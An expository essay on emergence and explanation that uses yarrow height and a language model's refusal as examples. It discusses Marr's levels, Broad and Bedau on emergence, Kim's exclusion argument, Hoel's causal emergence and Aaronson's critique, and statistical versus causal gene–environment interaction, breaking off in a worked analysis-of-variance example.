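# Do Complex Systems Need Higher-Level Explanations? Emergence, Gene–Environment Interaction and the Interpretation of Neural Networks

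## The argument and the ideas it uses

A complex system is one whose behaviour depends on how its many parts act on one another. People who study such systems disagree about what it takes to explain them. The disagreement arises whether a botanist is asking why a plant grew tall or an engineer is asking why a neural network refused a request. A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples, and chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on very large ones.

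Both questions have several true answers. The plant grew tall because it stood in a good spot, or because it came from tall stock, or because certain hormones made the cells of its stem stretch. The network refused because its makers trained it to turn down dangerous requests, or because the wording looked dangerous, or because several billion multiplications came out as they did. The dispute is over whether the most detailed answer could ever be enough by itself. The argument from emergence is that it could not:

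1. The behaviour of a complex system depends on interactions among many parts, and between the parts and their surroundings.
2. Nobody can explain behaviour of that kind at the lowest level.
3. A trained neural network is such a system, and its lowest level is its weights, the numbers that training fixed.
4. So nobody can explain a network's decisions from its weights.

Dean Ball argued much like this in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball calls neural networks "emergent orders", organised systems that nobody organised, an idea Ball found in Friedrich Hayek's work on markets. Ball puts crystals, evolution and brains in the same class and holds that its members are almost always inscrutable. Crystals fit this claim poorly, since physicists explain their shapes rather well from the way atoms bond and pack. Other critics of current research on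 the insides of networks draw a milder conclusion from emergence, that researchers should study a model at several levels and combine what they find.

The argument sounds the same whether "emergence" is meant in its strong or its weak sense. In the strong sense, a whole has powers that do not follow from its parts, even in principle. In the weak sense, the powers do follow from the parts, but they can be derived only by working through the interactions step by step.

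### The plant

The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the words "genotype" and "phenotype" in 1909, and their meanings have changed considerably since (Dietrich and DiMarco 2026, *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*). Today an organism's genotype is its hereditary make-up, chiefly its DNA, or just the few genes a researcher is studying. Its phenotype is its characteristics, such as size, shape, metabolism and behaviour. The relation is many-to-many, because one genotype can produce different phenotypes in different conditions and different genotypes can produce the same phenotype.

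A complex trait, such as plant height, is one that many genetic and non-genetic factors shape together. For maize shoots, *Genome-Wide Association and Selective Sweep Analyses Reveal Candidate Genes* lists temperature, light, humidity and soil water among the likely influences. It also notes that some of the genetic signals found in one greenhouse may hold only under that greenhouse's conditions.

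An experiment from the 1940s shows why the warning is needed. Jens Clausen, David Keck and William Hiesey collected young *Achillea* plants (yarrow) from the wild, cut each into three pieces with the same genotype, and grew the pieces at low, medium and high elevation in the Sierra Nevada. Dietrich and DiMarco report that the genotype that grew tallest at the lowest site was the shortest at the middle site and the second tallest at the highest. Saying that the plant "has the genes of a tall plant" therefore doesn't adequately explain its height at the lowest site, because the same genes produced the shortest plant at the middle site. People usually have results like this in mind when they say that genes and environment interact, but "interact" has a statistical and a causal sense that are easy to confuse.

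### The network

A language model is a network that continues a text. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, while the other layers consist of neurons and process the information within each position. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is a sequence of tokens picked in this way.

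A neuron in such a network is a small sum. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*s are the inputs, the *w*s are the weights, *b* is another number set by training, and *a* is the neuron's activation. A common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others alone. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = 0. If the second input is 1, raising the first from 0 to 1 raises the activation from 0 to 1. If the second input is 5, the same change has no effect, because the total only rises from −5 to −3 and *f* turns both into zero. The effect of one input therefore depends on the other, which is an interaction, and the two weights and *f* fully explain it. So interaction cannot be the only reason people are unable to explain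 a network with billions of weights.

The weights stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations change with every input. The weights start at random values, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's predictions of the next token. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability research tries to find out what they learned, and mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the network's internal workings.

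A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, although researchers in that branch hoped at first that each neuron would have a single meaning. Lindsey and colleagues give the usual explanation, known as superposition, which is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A feature may be spread over many neurons.

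Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) collects uses in which it means a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or a node in a larger diagram, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that features, as mechanisms, are also underdetermined, because a model's activity can be divided into features in more than one way.

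A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out part of a computation. Lindsey and colleagues study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They find that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. An explanation of the refusal at this level would likewise name the features that the request activated and trace how they raised the score of a reply that declines it.

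Most interpretability methods need activations as well as weights, so somebody has to run the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) remarks that working from the weights alone is closer to reading a program than to observing a computation. If the conclusion of the argument from emergence is only that the weights, with no input and no run, do not explain a decision, it is true but not very interesting, since nobody can say why a network refused a request without looking at the request. The claim worth testing is that the weights, the input and the resulting activations together still do not explain the decision.

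### Levels and reduction

A level of description is a set of variables used to describe a system. At the molecular level, a description of the tall plant involves temperature sensors and hormones. *Genetic regulation of stem elongation and thickening in ornamental plants* reports that in thale cress, sensor proteins pass a signal to a regulator called PIF4, which combines several hormone pathways and helps cells lengthen. At the level of cells, *The Physiological Basis of Alfalfa Plant Height Establishment* identifies the division and expansion of cells in the stem's growing tissue as decisive. One level further up, a farmer talks about varieties and fields. Reducing a higher level to a lower one means explaining what the higher level describes entirely in terms of the lower level.

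Which level counts as "lowest" depends on where one decides to stop. There are molecules and atoms below a plant's genes, and below a network's weights there are the transistors of the chip that runs it. The same weights give the same answers on a different chip, apart from rounding differences, which is a fair reason to stop at the weights. But anyone who stops there has already accepted that some physical detail is irrelevant to why the network refused.

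The best-known scheme of levels for information-processing systems comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr's 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguishes four "nearly independent" levels. The 1982 book *Vision* has three, and its opening chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach*, explains them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

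The top level is what the register computes and why. The register adds because addition is the only operation that fits our expectations about shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level is the procedure, which includes a way of writing numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and a method for combining them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the material that carries out the procedure, and different materials can carry out the same one, as when a child with a pencil follows the same steps as the register's wires and transistors.

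Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's levels to neural networks. The top level is the task the network is trained to do, chiefly predicting the next token. The middle level covers the representations and procedures the model uses, which researchers can infer from its pattern of errors, much as psychologists do with people. The bottom level consists of neurons and circuits. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) places circuits differently. It defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, and algorithms belong to Marr's middle level. The same discovery about a circuit can therefore count as a success for low-level explanation or as proof that higher levels are indispensable. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also points out that, until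 someone has interpreted the network, the only "algorithm" anyone can name is the whole pass from input to output.

Marr's chapter supports adding levels of explanation, but not the emergence argument's idea that the lower levels do not determine a system's behaviour. Marr argues that a complex system can almost never be understood by simple extrapolation from its elementary components, and compares studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would not tell us why the cell exists or how to build one. The same worry applies to finding a "refusal feature". But Marr also wanted the levels "linked, at least in principle, into a cohesive whole", and thought that some phenomena, such as the afterimage of a light bulb, belong mainly to the physical mechanism.

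### Four things "explain" can mean

The premises say "explain" without saying what would count, and at least four things might.

One way to explain a behaviour is to derive it. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that a scientific explanation is a valid deductive argument from true premises, including at least one law of nature, to the fact being explained. By this standard, if the rules of arithmetic stand in for laws, the network's refusal already has an explanation at the level of its weights. Anyone with the weights, the request and any random numbers the program used to pick tokens could calculate the refusal. Nobody can do this for the plant, because nobody has the corresponding list of facts about it.

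To predict an event is to know beforehand that it will happen. This differs from deriving it, though Hempel conflated the two because a good derivation shows that the event was to be expected. A user who has watched a model decline forty similar requests can predict the next refusal without deriving it. A derivation can also exist without offering a quicker way to learn the outcome. Ball takes this idea, called computational irreducibility, from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. For some systems, even a person with all the information must do as much computation as the system itself to learn what it will do.

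Another kind of explanation cites causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the standard example of how this differs from derivation. One can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height because it does not cause it. And "my knee hit the desk" explains the spilt ink without stating a law. In a network, researchers find causes by intervening. They can suppress a feature, for example, and see whether the refusal goes away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that can be tested by interventions and also predicts new examples. By that standard, a list of all the weights is not an explanation until someone identifies which of them matter to the behaviour.

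Finally, an explanation can be something that gives a person understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a tradition that treats explaining as a kind of communication, which succeeds when it answers someone's question and so depends on the listener. A printout of every multiplication behind the refusal would be a complete derivation of it, but reading it wouldn't help anyone understand the refusal.

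Ball's essay shows why the choice matters. Ball grants that everything inside a network "can be measured with perfect precision", quotes Wolfram's remark that we can trace all the computational steps, and expects engineers to make these systems fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable. But Ball doubts that there will be a "why" at human scale, an account that satisfies human reason. This is mainly a claim about understanding, though Ball also makes a smaller claim about perfect prediction. The main claim may be right, but part of the evidence for it is a suggestion by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that many features may be too rare to find without significant breakthroughs. That suggestion concerns what researchers can detect and does not show that the weights leave anything undetermined.

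The yarrow experiment shows that how a genotype does at one elevation is a poor guide to how it will do at another. The prediction fails because the information is incomplete, which leaves open whether molecules could explain the height of any one of those plants. To get from this result to the conclusion that "nobody can explain a network's decisions from its weights", the argument from emergence needs an obstacle that remains when the information is complete. That obstacle could be irreducibility in principle, interaction, size, or the difficulty of finding the right description, and each requires quite different evidence.

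## What it means for behaviour to be emergent

Irreducibility in principle would be the most serious of the four obstacles. If some behaviour of a whole did not follow from its parts, no amount of data or computing power would let anyone explain it by studying those parts, such as the weights and activations of a neural network. Philosophers have defended a precise version of this idea since the 1920s. Most scientists who call something emergent have a weaker claim in mind, and many language-model researchers mean something different from both.

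### Strong emergence

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic statement of the strong sense in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), which addressed a dispute between two camps of biologists. One camp, the mechanists, held that a living body contains only materials that could also occur in non-living things, and that its behaviour is "wholly deducible" from its structure, its components and the laws those components obey elsewhere. Broad's model for such a deduction was a set of particles attracting one another by gravity. One law gives the pull between any two particles, and adding up the pulls gives the behaviour of the whole set, however large.

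According to an emergent theory, for some wholes, somebody could know everything about how the components behave alone and in other combinations, and exactly how they fit together in this whole, and still be unable, even in principle, to deduce what the whole will do. Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible examples. Nothing then known about oxygen and hydrogen separately gave any reason to expect that they would combine into water. Physicists began to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics in 1927, which weakened the example. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* reports that Brian McLaughlin, who wrote the history of Broad's movement, considers the view perfectly coherent but finds no empirical evidence for it at present.

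Later defenders add a claim about causes. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers Timothy O'Connor's version the clearest. In that version, the parts determine the emergent property, but none of them has it. The property also affects the parts directly, through a power that does not come from the parts' interactions with one another. Bedau grants that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", because nobody can explain where the extra power comes from. Bedau also looked for a science that uses the idea. Philosophers kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, then about twenty-five years old, whereas a flourishing research programme would have given them more to cite.

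### Weak emergence

Bedau proposed a milder notion, weak emergence. A system's large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the system's parts and the conditions outside the system, "but only by simulation". Simulating a system means applying its rules to its parts one moment after the next.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life illustrates this. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Anyone who knows this can predict, without running the game, that an undisturbed glider will have moved a million cells after four million steps. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino,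 changes irregularly and scatters smaller patterns in all directions. Bedau asks whether it grows for ever. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to run the game, which showed that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps.

The same rule fully determines both patterns. The glider's position can be predicted without simulating every step, but the R pentomino's fate seemingly cannot, so only the R pentomino's fate is a candidate for weak emergence. By definition, a weakly emergent state can be derived from the lowest level, so anyone who calls a behaviour emergent in Bedau's sense accepts that the lowest level determines it.

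Critics doubt that weak emergence reflects anything beyond the limits of the people doing the derivations, an objection that *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to the philosopher Jessica Wilson. Bedau replies that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. The reply is fair, but it makes weak emergence in this strict sense harder to establish, because one has to show that no shortcut exists, and failing to find one isn't enough.

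Bedau acknowledges that simulations can be too long and too full of accidental detail for anyone to take in, and that they can hide a simpler explanation at a higher level. A derivation by simulation may leave people without understanding, and Ball makes a similar point about neural networks. Bedau's idea also closely resembles computational irreducibility, which Ball borrows from Wolfram.

### Taking apart and building up

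The physicist Philip Anderson accepted reductionism in his essay "More Is Different" (1972), though the essay has become the usual citation for the claim that reductionism fails. *Emergence Explained* (2008), a draft paper on emergence, quotes his statement that "we must all start with reductionism, which I fully accept". He argued that being able to trace everything back to simple laws does not mean we can start from those laws and rebuild the world. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics but is not merely applied physics, because people need new concepts at each new scale and have to do new research to find them.

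Anderson argues largely from symmetry. Many arrangements of matter are equivalent under the basic laws, but a large enough piece of matter settles into one of them. The atoms in a crystal, for example, have particular places, although the laws are the same everywhere in space. The laws allow crystals, and physicists who have seen one can explain it, but someone who knew only the laws would struggle to think of it.

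For a neural network, one direction is to trace a refusal that has already happened back through the activations and weights, and the other is to start from the weights and list everything the network will ever be able to do. Anderson's point gives reason to expect the second to be much harder, but the argument from emergence is about the first.

### Whether higher levels cause anything

An opposite worry comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If the lowest level is enough to bring everything about, perhaps higher levels do nothing. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) gives the gist: causal power at two scales at once would be twice what the world needs. Kim directed the argument at minds and brains, but it works just as well with a network that refuses a request. Suppose that a feature standing for danger was active at the time. The argument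 then goes:

1. The feature's being active is not the same thing as the exact pattern of activations that occurred, since many slightly different patterns would also have counted as the feature being active.
2. The exact pattern settles whether the feature is active.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here the exact pattern, together with the weights, was sufficient for the refusal.
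4. No event has two separate sufficient causes at once, apart from coincidences such as two snipers hitting one target at the same moment.
5. The refusal was not a coincidence of that kind.
6. So the feature did not cause the refusal.

Kim concluded that mental states can be causes only if they reduce to physical ones, which means giving up the first premise. Strong emergentists reject the third. Christian List and Peter Menzies rejected the fourth in a 2009 paper on the limits of the exclusion principle.

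They reply that a cause must make a difference, meaning that the effect follows if the cause is present and would not have followed if it had been absent. The exact pattern of activations does not meet the second condition. Without it, the network would probably have had a very similar pattern, the danger feature would still have been active, and the network would still have refused. The danger feature meets both conditions, so in this case the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. The reverse is true in cases where small changes to the pattern would have changed the outcome. Which case applies is an empirical question, and researchers can investigate it by making small changes to a network's activations and checking whether the reply changes.

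With this reply, we can keep higher-level causes and still accept the third premise. The exact pattern and the weights are still sufficient for the refusal, and anyone who has them can still derive it. Whether the difference-making cause also gives the better explanation is a separate question that depends on multiple realisability and proportionality.

Working scientists tend not to worry about this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has little patience for talk of emergence. In his 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, he accepts both that people scratch their noses because they itch and that the particles in a nose determine what it does. He sees no contradiction between these claims, just a vast network of mechanisms to work out.

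### Testing both notions on a network

If a chatbot's caution were strongly emergent and acted on the network with a power of its own, at least one activation would have to differ from what the weights and earlier activations yield. Engineers can recompute any activation, on any chip, and get the same number apart from rounding, so no extra power is affecting the result. The case against strong emergence in a yarrow plant is much less direct. Nobody can run this check on a plant, so the case has to rest on the general success of chemistry and molecular biology.

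The argument from emergence concerns only behaviour, in this case a network's decisions, which are numbers produced by a calculation. Broad thought that felt qualities, such as the look of red, need laws of their own that no knowledge of particles would supply. Someone who agrees with him could ask whether a network has any such qualities, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer.

That leaves weak emergence, which still takes care to apply. Deriving a refusal by simulation just means running the network. A large model's behaviour is weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense only if there is no shorter way to derive it, and nobody has shown that. A network trained to add numbers might follow a one-line formula, which would make its answers predictable without simulation, more like the glider than the R pentomino. We can safely say only that people currently have no shortcut for most of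 what large models do.

Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, appears to disagree. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that the abilities of language models arise from the cooperation of neurons and do not reduce to what the individual neurons do. The paper calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible", meaning that nobody can work out a model's abilities analytically from its neurons, or its neurons from its abilities. It also argues that nobody could deduce a model's power to generalise from a detailed description of each neuron's activity, in principle as well as in practice.

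Havlík uses the language of strong emergence, but the supporting argument concerns weak emergence. Havlík grants that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic and gives the same output for the same input. To explain the irreducibility, Havlík quotes Bedau on "underivability without simulation", a mark of weak emergence, and suggests that something similar may hold for networks.

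Havlík's other evidence is no stronger. One example is that the ability to recognise cats belongs to the whole network and not to any single neuron. That is true, but no single cog of a clock can tell the time either, and clockmakers can still explain how a clock works from its parts. Broad's test allowed the deducer to know how the parts fit together as well as what each part does, and in a network that information is in the weights. A list of neurons without their connections would not be enough to deduce what the network does, but nobody has to work from such a list alone.

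Havlík also points to randomness and sensitivity. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one of the random starting weights by about one ten-billionth can affect the result as much as redrawing all of them. This makes it hard to foresee which network a training run will produce, but the network's weights can be read once the run is over. Randomness during training or in picking tokens doesn't block a derivation in Bedau's sense either, because Bedau counts all such accidents among the outside conditions given to the simulation as input.

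In at least one case, researchers have predicted when a network would acquire an ability, so it is too strong to say as a general rule that nobody can learn what a network will be able to do except by training it and looking. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) studied induction, the ability to notice that a passage is repeating and to continue it. It fitted a formula for the onset of this ability on five models of the Pythia family, then used the formula with the same constants to predict when six further models would acquire it. All six predictions fell within 25 per cent of the true time, with a median error of 5 per cent. A less demanding version used one internal measurement taken after 0.36 per cent of training, when none of the models yet showed any sign of the ability, and its median error was 12.8 per cent. Induction is one simple ability, and nobody has done the same for, say, legal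 reasoning.

Havlík's best point concerns whether general laws can be derived from lower-level ones. Philosophers still dispute whether the laws of heat follow from the mechanics of molecules, because the derivations rely on quantities that physicists have to get from experiments. Something similar may hold for the smooth curves that relate a language model's error to its size, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared to the gas laws, hoping that somebody would find the underlying theory. General regularities across many networks could resist derivation in this way, but a single refusal by a single network does not.

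### Emergence as a shorter description

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) take the mark of emergence to be that a shorter description becomes available. Their standard example is a fluid, which can be described by every molecule's position and momentum, or by a few bulk quantities and the equations of fluid dynamics. The bulk quantities are coarse-grained, meaning that each lumps many microscopic states together. They also "screen off" the details, so that once one knows them, knowing more about individual molecules no longer improves the prediction. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell read Anderson's slogan "more is different" in the same way, taking the difference to be the new set of variables and rules.

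They list five signs that usually accompany emergence, of which some should be present:

- The system reorganises as the number of parts grows.
- It changes abruptly at a critical point, as water does when it freezes.
- It uses compressed representations internally.
- It finds a new "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task carries over to others.

In a fluid, structure arises from simple parts obeying simple rules, whereas training a language model adjusts every part individually and puts in a great deal of knowledge from outside. Good performance alone is therefore little evidence of emergence, and Krakauer and colleagues also require evidence of compact variables inside the network. Their best candidate is a small model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. They remain cautious even about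 this case, because another group described the same internals as a large collection of rules of thumb.

The argument from emergence looks odd given this definition. If Krakauer and colleagues are right about what emergence is, finding it in a network makes the network easier to explain, because it means that a manageable description exists. Without emergence, explaining the network would be hopeless, because no description shorter than the full list of weights and activations would be adequate. They also hold that researchers have to examine the microscopic workings beneath the behaviour to establish that the shorter description is real.

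In most writing on language models, "emergent" means something else. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised this use in 2022, when they called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent. Some of these jumps depend on the scoring. If a four-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising the accuracy per digit from 50 to 90 per cent lifts the score from about 6 to 66 per cent. Researchers still disagree about how many jumps would remain under a smoother measure. Their dispute is about how abilities appear as models grow, and it doesn't settle how to explain what a trained model does.

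### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to settle the matter quantitatively. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he argues that a coarse description can carry more causal information than the complete microscopic one. That would surprise reductionists, who hold that the complete description leaves nothing out.

The number is called effective information. Take a system with a finite list of states, set it to one of them at random, with equal chances, and let it run for one step. Effective information is the mutual information between the state one chose and the state that follows, that is, how much knowing the first reduces one's uncertainty about the second:

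*EI* = *H*(next state) − *H*(next state | chosen state)

*H* is uncertainty in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing among four takes two. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state before one knows which state was chosen, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once one knows. The score is high when different interventions reliably have different effects. It is lowered by noise and by overlap, where many states lead to the same next state.

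For example, a system might have four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three with probability ⅓ each. From state 4, it stays in state 4. If we set the system to each of the four states with equal probability, all four are equally likely at the next step, so the first term is 2 bits. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits if we set the system to state 1, 2 or 3, which happens three times out of four, and zero if we set it to state 4. The second term is therefore ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, and effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

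We can now group states 1 to 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we set A or B with equal probability, there is one bit of uncertainty about the next state before we know which was set and none after, so effective information is 1 bit. This is higher than for the ungrouped description, and Hoel calls the gain causal emergence. The gain can be larger in bigger systems. With a thousand states, 999 of which move at random among themselves, effective information drops to about 0.01 bits for the ungrouped description but stays at 1 bit for the grouped one.

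Grouping can raise the score even in a system without noise. Hoel gives a deterministic network of six logic gates that scores 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits after grouping, because many of its microscopic states have the same effect. This matters for neural networks, which are also deterministic and in which different states often have the same effect. For example, the neuron described earlier turned every negative total into zero.

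Aaronson calls the whole effect "a normalization issue". The two scores in the example come from two different experiments. Equal chances for A and B mean that state 4 gets half the weight and states 1, 2 and 3 get a sixth each, whereas the microscopic calculation gave every state a quarter. If one uses the same weights for both descriptions, the difference disappears:

| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four separate states | States 1–3 grouped |
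|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| ⅙, ⅙, ⅙, ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's gain comes from comparing the 0.81 in the first row with the 1 in the second. When all states are weighted equally, the thousand-state system scores so low only because the experimenter rarely picks the one state that behaves differently. When the two descriptions use matching weights, the grouped one can never score higher, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group, but not the reverse.

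Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that matching the weights is the real mistake. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter flips the switch up and down equally often. Aaronson's proposal would require first counting the microscopic arrangements that make up each position, which no experimenter does. This is a reasonable defence of equal weights for an experiment on switches, but it doesn't show that the microscopic description lacks anything. Hoel doesn't claim that it does, and he insists in the same post that fixing everything at the lower scale also fixes everything at the higher scale.

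In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object that Hoel's method can group states that have different effects, and then defines an intervention on the group as an even average over its members. They compare this to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid. If the two kinds affect the heart differently, "raising cholesterol" has no definite effect unless we specify which kind rose, and assuming an even split would be arbitrary. They also object that the theorist adds the equal weights, which may never occur in the system itself.

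Hoel later conceded in a blog post, *Now published*, that the first version had "holes and flaws". *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) no longer bases the theory on effective information. It scores a description by how reliably causes produce their effects and how specifically effects point back to their causes. It then credits each scale with whatever that scale adds as one groups more and more states. Hoel reports that the gains remain under different choices of weights, even when both scales use the frequencies that actually occur.

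The four-state example shows why. One form of the new score is the old information divided by the maximum possible for that number of states, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The separate states score 0.81 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.41 with equal weights and 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 with the weights that match the grouping. The grouped description scores 1. So Aaronson's correction no longer removes the gain, but the remaining gain comes from the division. The four-state description scores lower because it distinguishes among states 1, 2 and 3, which makes no difference to what happens next. This is a good reason to say that the description has too much detail, but it doesn't support the idea that something is missing from it. Hoel says explicitly that causal emergence can occur in systems that reduce fully to their smallest scale.

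Applications to neural networks are still modest. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, fed random activations into each layer of very small networks and measured how much information reached the next layer, a quantity called effective information. It changed most while the networks' errors were falling fastest. The calculation required so much computation that they had to shrink images of handwritten digits to five by five pixels and leave out half of the digits, so the method is still far from being usable on the networks behind chatbots.

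Newer studies mostly use other measures. *Emergence* (2025), a review, contrasts Hoel's theory with one by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, which does not need a grouping chosen in advance. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied a measure of this second kind to a small network that predicts the next step of a changing signal. They measured how well a three-number summary of the network's activity predicts its own future, then subtracted the sum of what each neuron alone predicts about that future. The score fell early in training and then rose, and networks with higher scores performed better on signals that were not in their training data. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, found that a related measure, taken early in training, predicted how much reward a learning agent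 would eventually receive.

These are useful findings about learning, but a high score on Rajpal and Goodman's measure is easy to misread. Suppose two neurons are each on or off at random, except that whether they match stays the same from one step to the next. Neither neuron's state alone helps predict whether they will match at the next step, but whether they match now predicts it perfectly, so the measure gives a full bit of emergence. Yet anyone can see whether they match by looking at both neurons together. The score is a reason not to study neurons one at a time, which interpretability researchers had largely stopped doing when they turned to features.

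## What gene–environment interaction means

According to the first premise of the argument from emergence, interaction is the obstacle to lower-level explanation. The usual evidence for interaction comes from living things. Whether it rules out a lower-level explanation depends on what "interact" means, and scientists have used the word in two senses since the 1930s.

### Patterns in populations and processes in organisms

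The statistical sense of interaction comes from Ronald Fisher, who invented the analysis of variance. Moore (2018), in *Gene×Environment interaction*, traces it to 1925, when Fisher considered cases sorted in two ways, A and B, and a change in A that "does not have the same effect in all B classes". In Moore's example, the effect of baking time on a pizza depends on the oven's temperature. A short time gives a good crust in a hot oven but raw dough in a cooler one, while a long time burns the crust in the hot oven but suits the cooler one.

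In the causal sense, genes and environments interact when they physically act on one another as an organism develops. Molecules in a cell act on its DNA and change how active the genes are, and some of those molecules come from food or elsewhere outside the body. According to Moore, every trait of every organism arises this way. Causal interaction happens inside one individual, whereas a statistical interaction is a pattern across many individuals.

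A statistical interaction can exist without a causal one. Moore imagines a researcher who measures the hair of a group of men from 1910, when Halley's Comet was closest to the sun, until the comet returned in 1986. The comet moves away until 1948 and then comes back, while the men's hair thins throughout. Hair loss therefore goes with increasing distance before 1948 and decreasing distance afterward. This reversal is a textbook statistical interaction, even though the comet has no effect on baldness.

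Conversely, Moore (2015) points out in *The Asymmetrical Bridge* that in a population where everyone eats the same food, diet accounts for none of the differences in IQ, even if IQ depends heavily on diet. Any interaction between diet and genes would also go undetected. Moore applies the same reasoning to a well-known 2003 report by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues that stressful events and a variant of a serotonin gene interact in depression. Two large reviews of later studies suggested that the finding does not replicate. Moore replies that depression may still develop through physical interactions between serotonin-related DNA and the bodily effects of stress.

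That is correct. But if every trait involves causal interaction, and no statistical result could show otherwise, then eye colour and depression both involve it, and saying that a trait involves it does not tell us whether the trait is hard to explain.

In *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate* (2007), the philosopher James Tabery connects the two senses with two kinds of question. Researchers in one tradition use statistics to ask how much of the variation in a population comes from genetic differences and how much from environmental ones. Researchers in the other intervene in development to learn how an individual comes to have the trait. Tabery later called these approaches "variation-partitioning" and "mechanism-elucidation". Fisher, who belonged to the first tradition, thought that interactions might complicate the partition but that nobody had proved them important. The embryologist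 Lancelot Hogben, who belonged to the second, thought that they arose from development itself and were the normal case.

The argument from emergence is about why a system behaves as it does, so it needs interaction in the causal sense. But much of the evidence people cite for interaction in humans is statistical.

### Two genotypes in two soils

The norm of reaction is the basic tool for describing how a genotype responds to its surroundings. It is a curve showing the trait value that one genotype produces in each environment. Richard Woltereck proposed the idea in 1909, as *Classifying Measures of Biological Variation* notes. The yarrow experiment measured three points on each plant's curve.

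Suppose a crop has two equally common genotypes. Genotype A yields 10 kilograms per plot in poor soil and 40 in rich soil, while genotype B yields 20 and 30. Their norms of reaction cross because B does better in poor soil and A does better in rich soil.

An analysis of variance splits each plot's deviation from the overall average into parts:

*Y* − *m* = (*G* − *m*) + (*E* − *m*) + *GE* + *e*

*Y* is the plot's yield, *m* the average of all plots, *G* the average for its genotype and *E* the average for its soil. *GE* is the interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the genotype and soil parts, and *e* is random error, which is zero here. If the soils are equally common, *m* is 25, both genotypes average 25, and poor soil averages 15. A plot of A in poor soil is 15 below the overall average. Soil accounts for 10 of that and genotype for none, so the remaining 5 is interaction.

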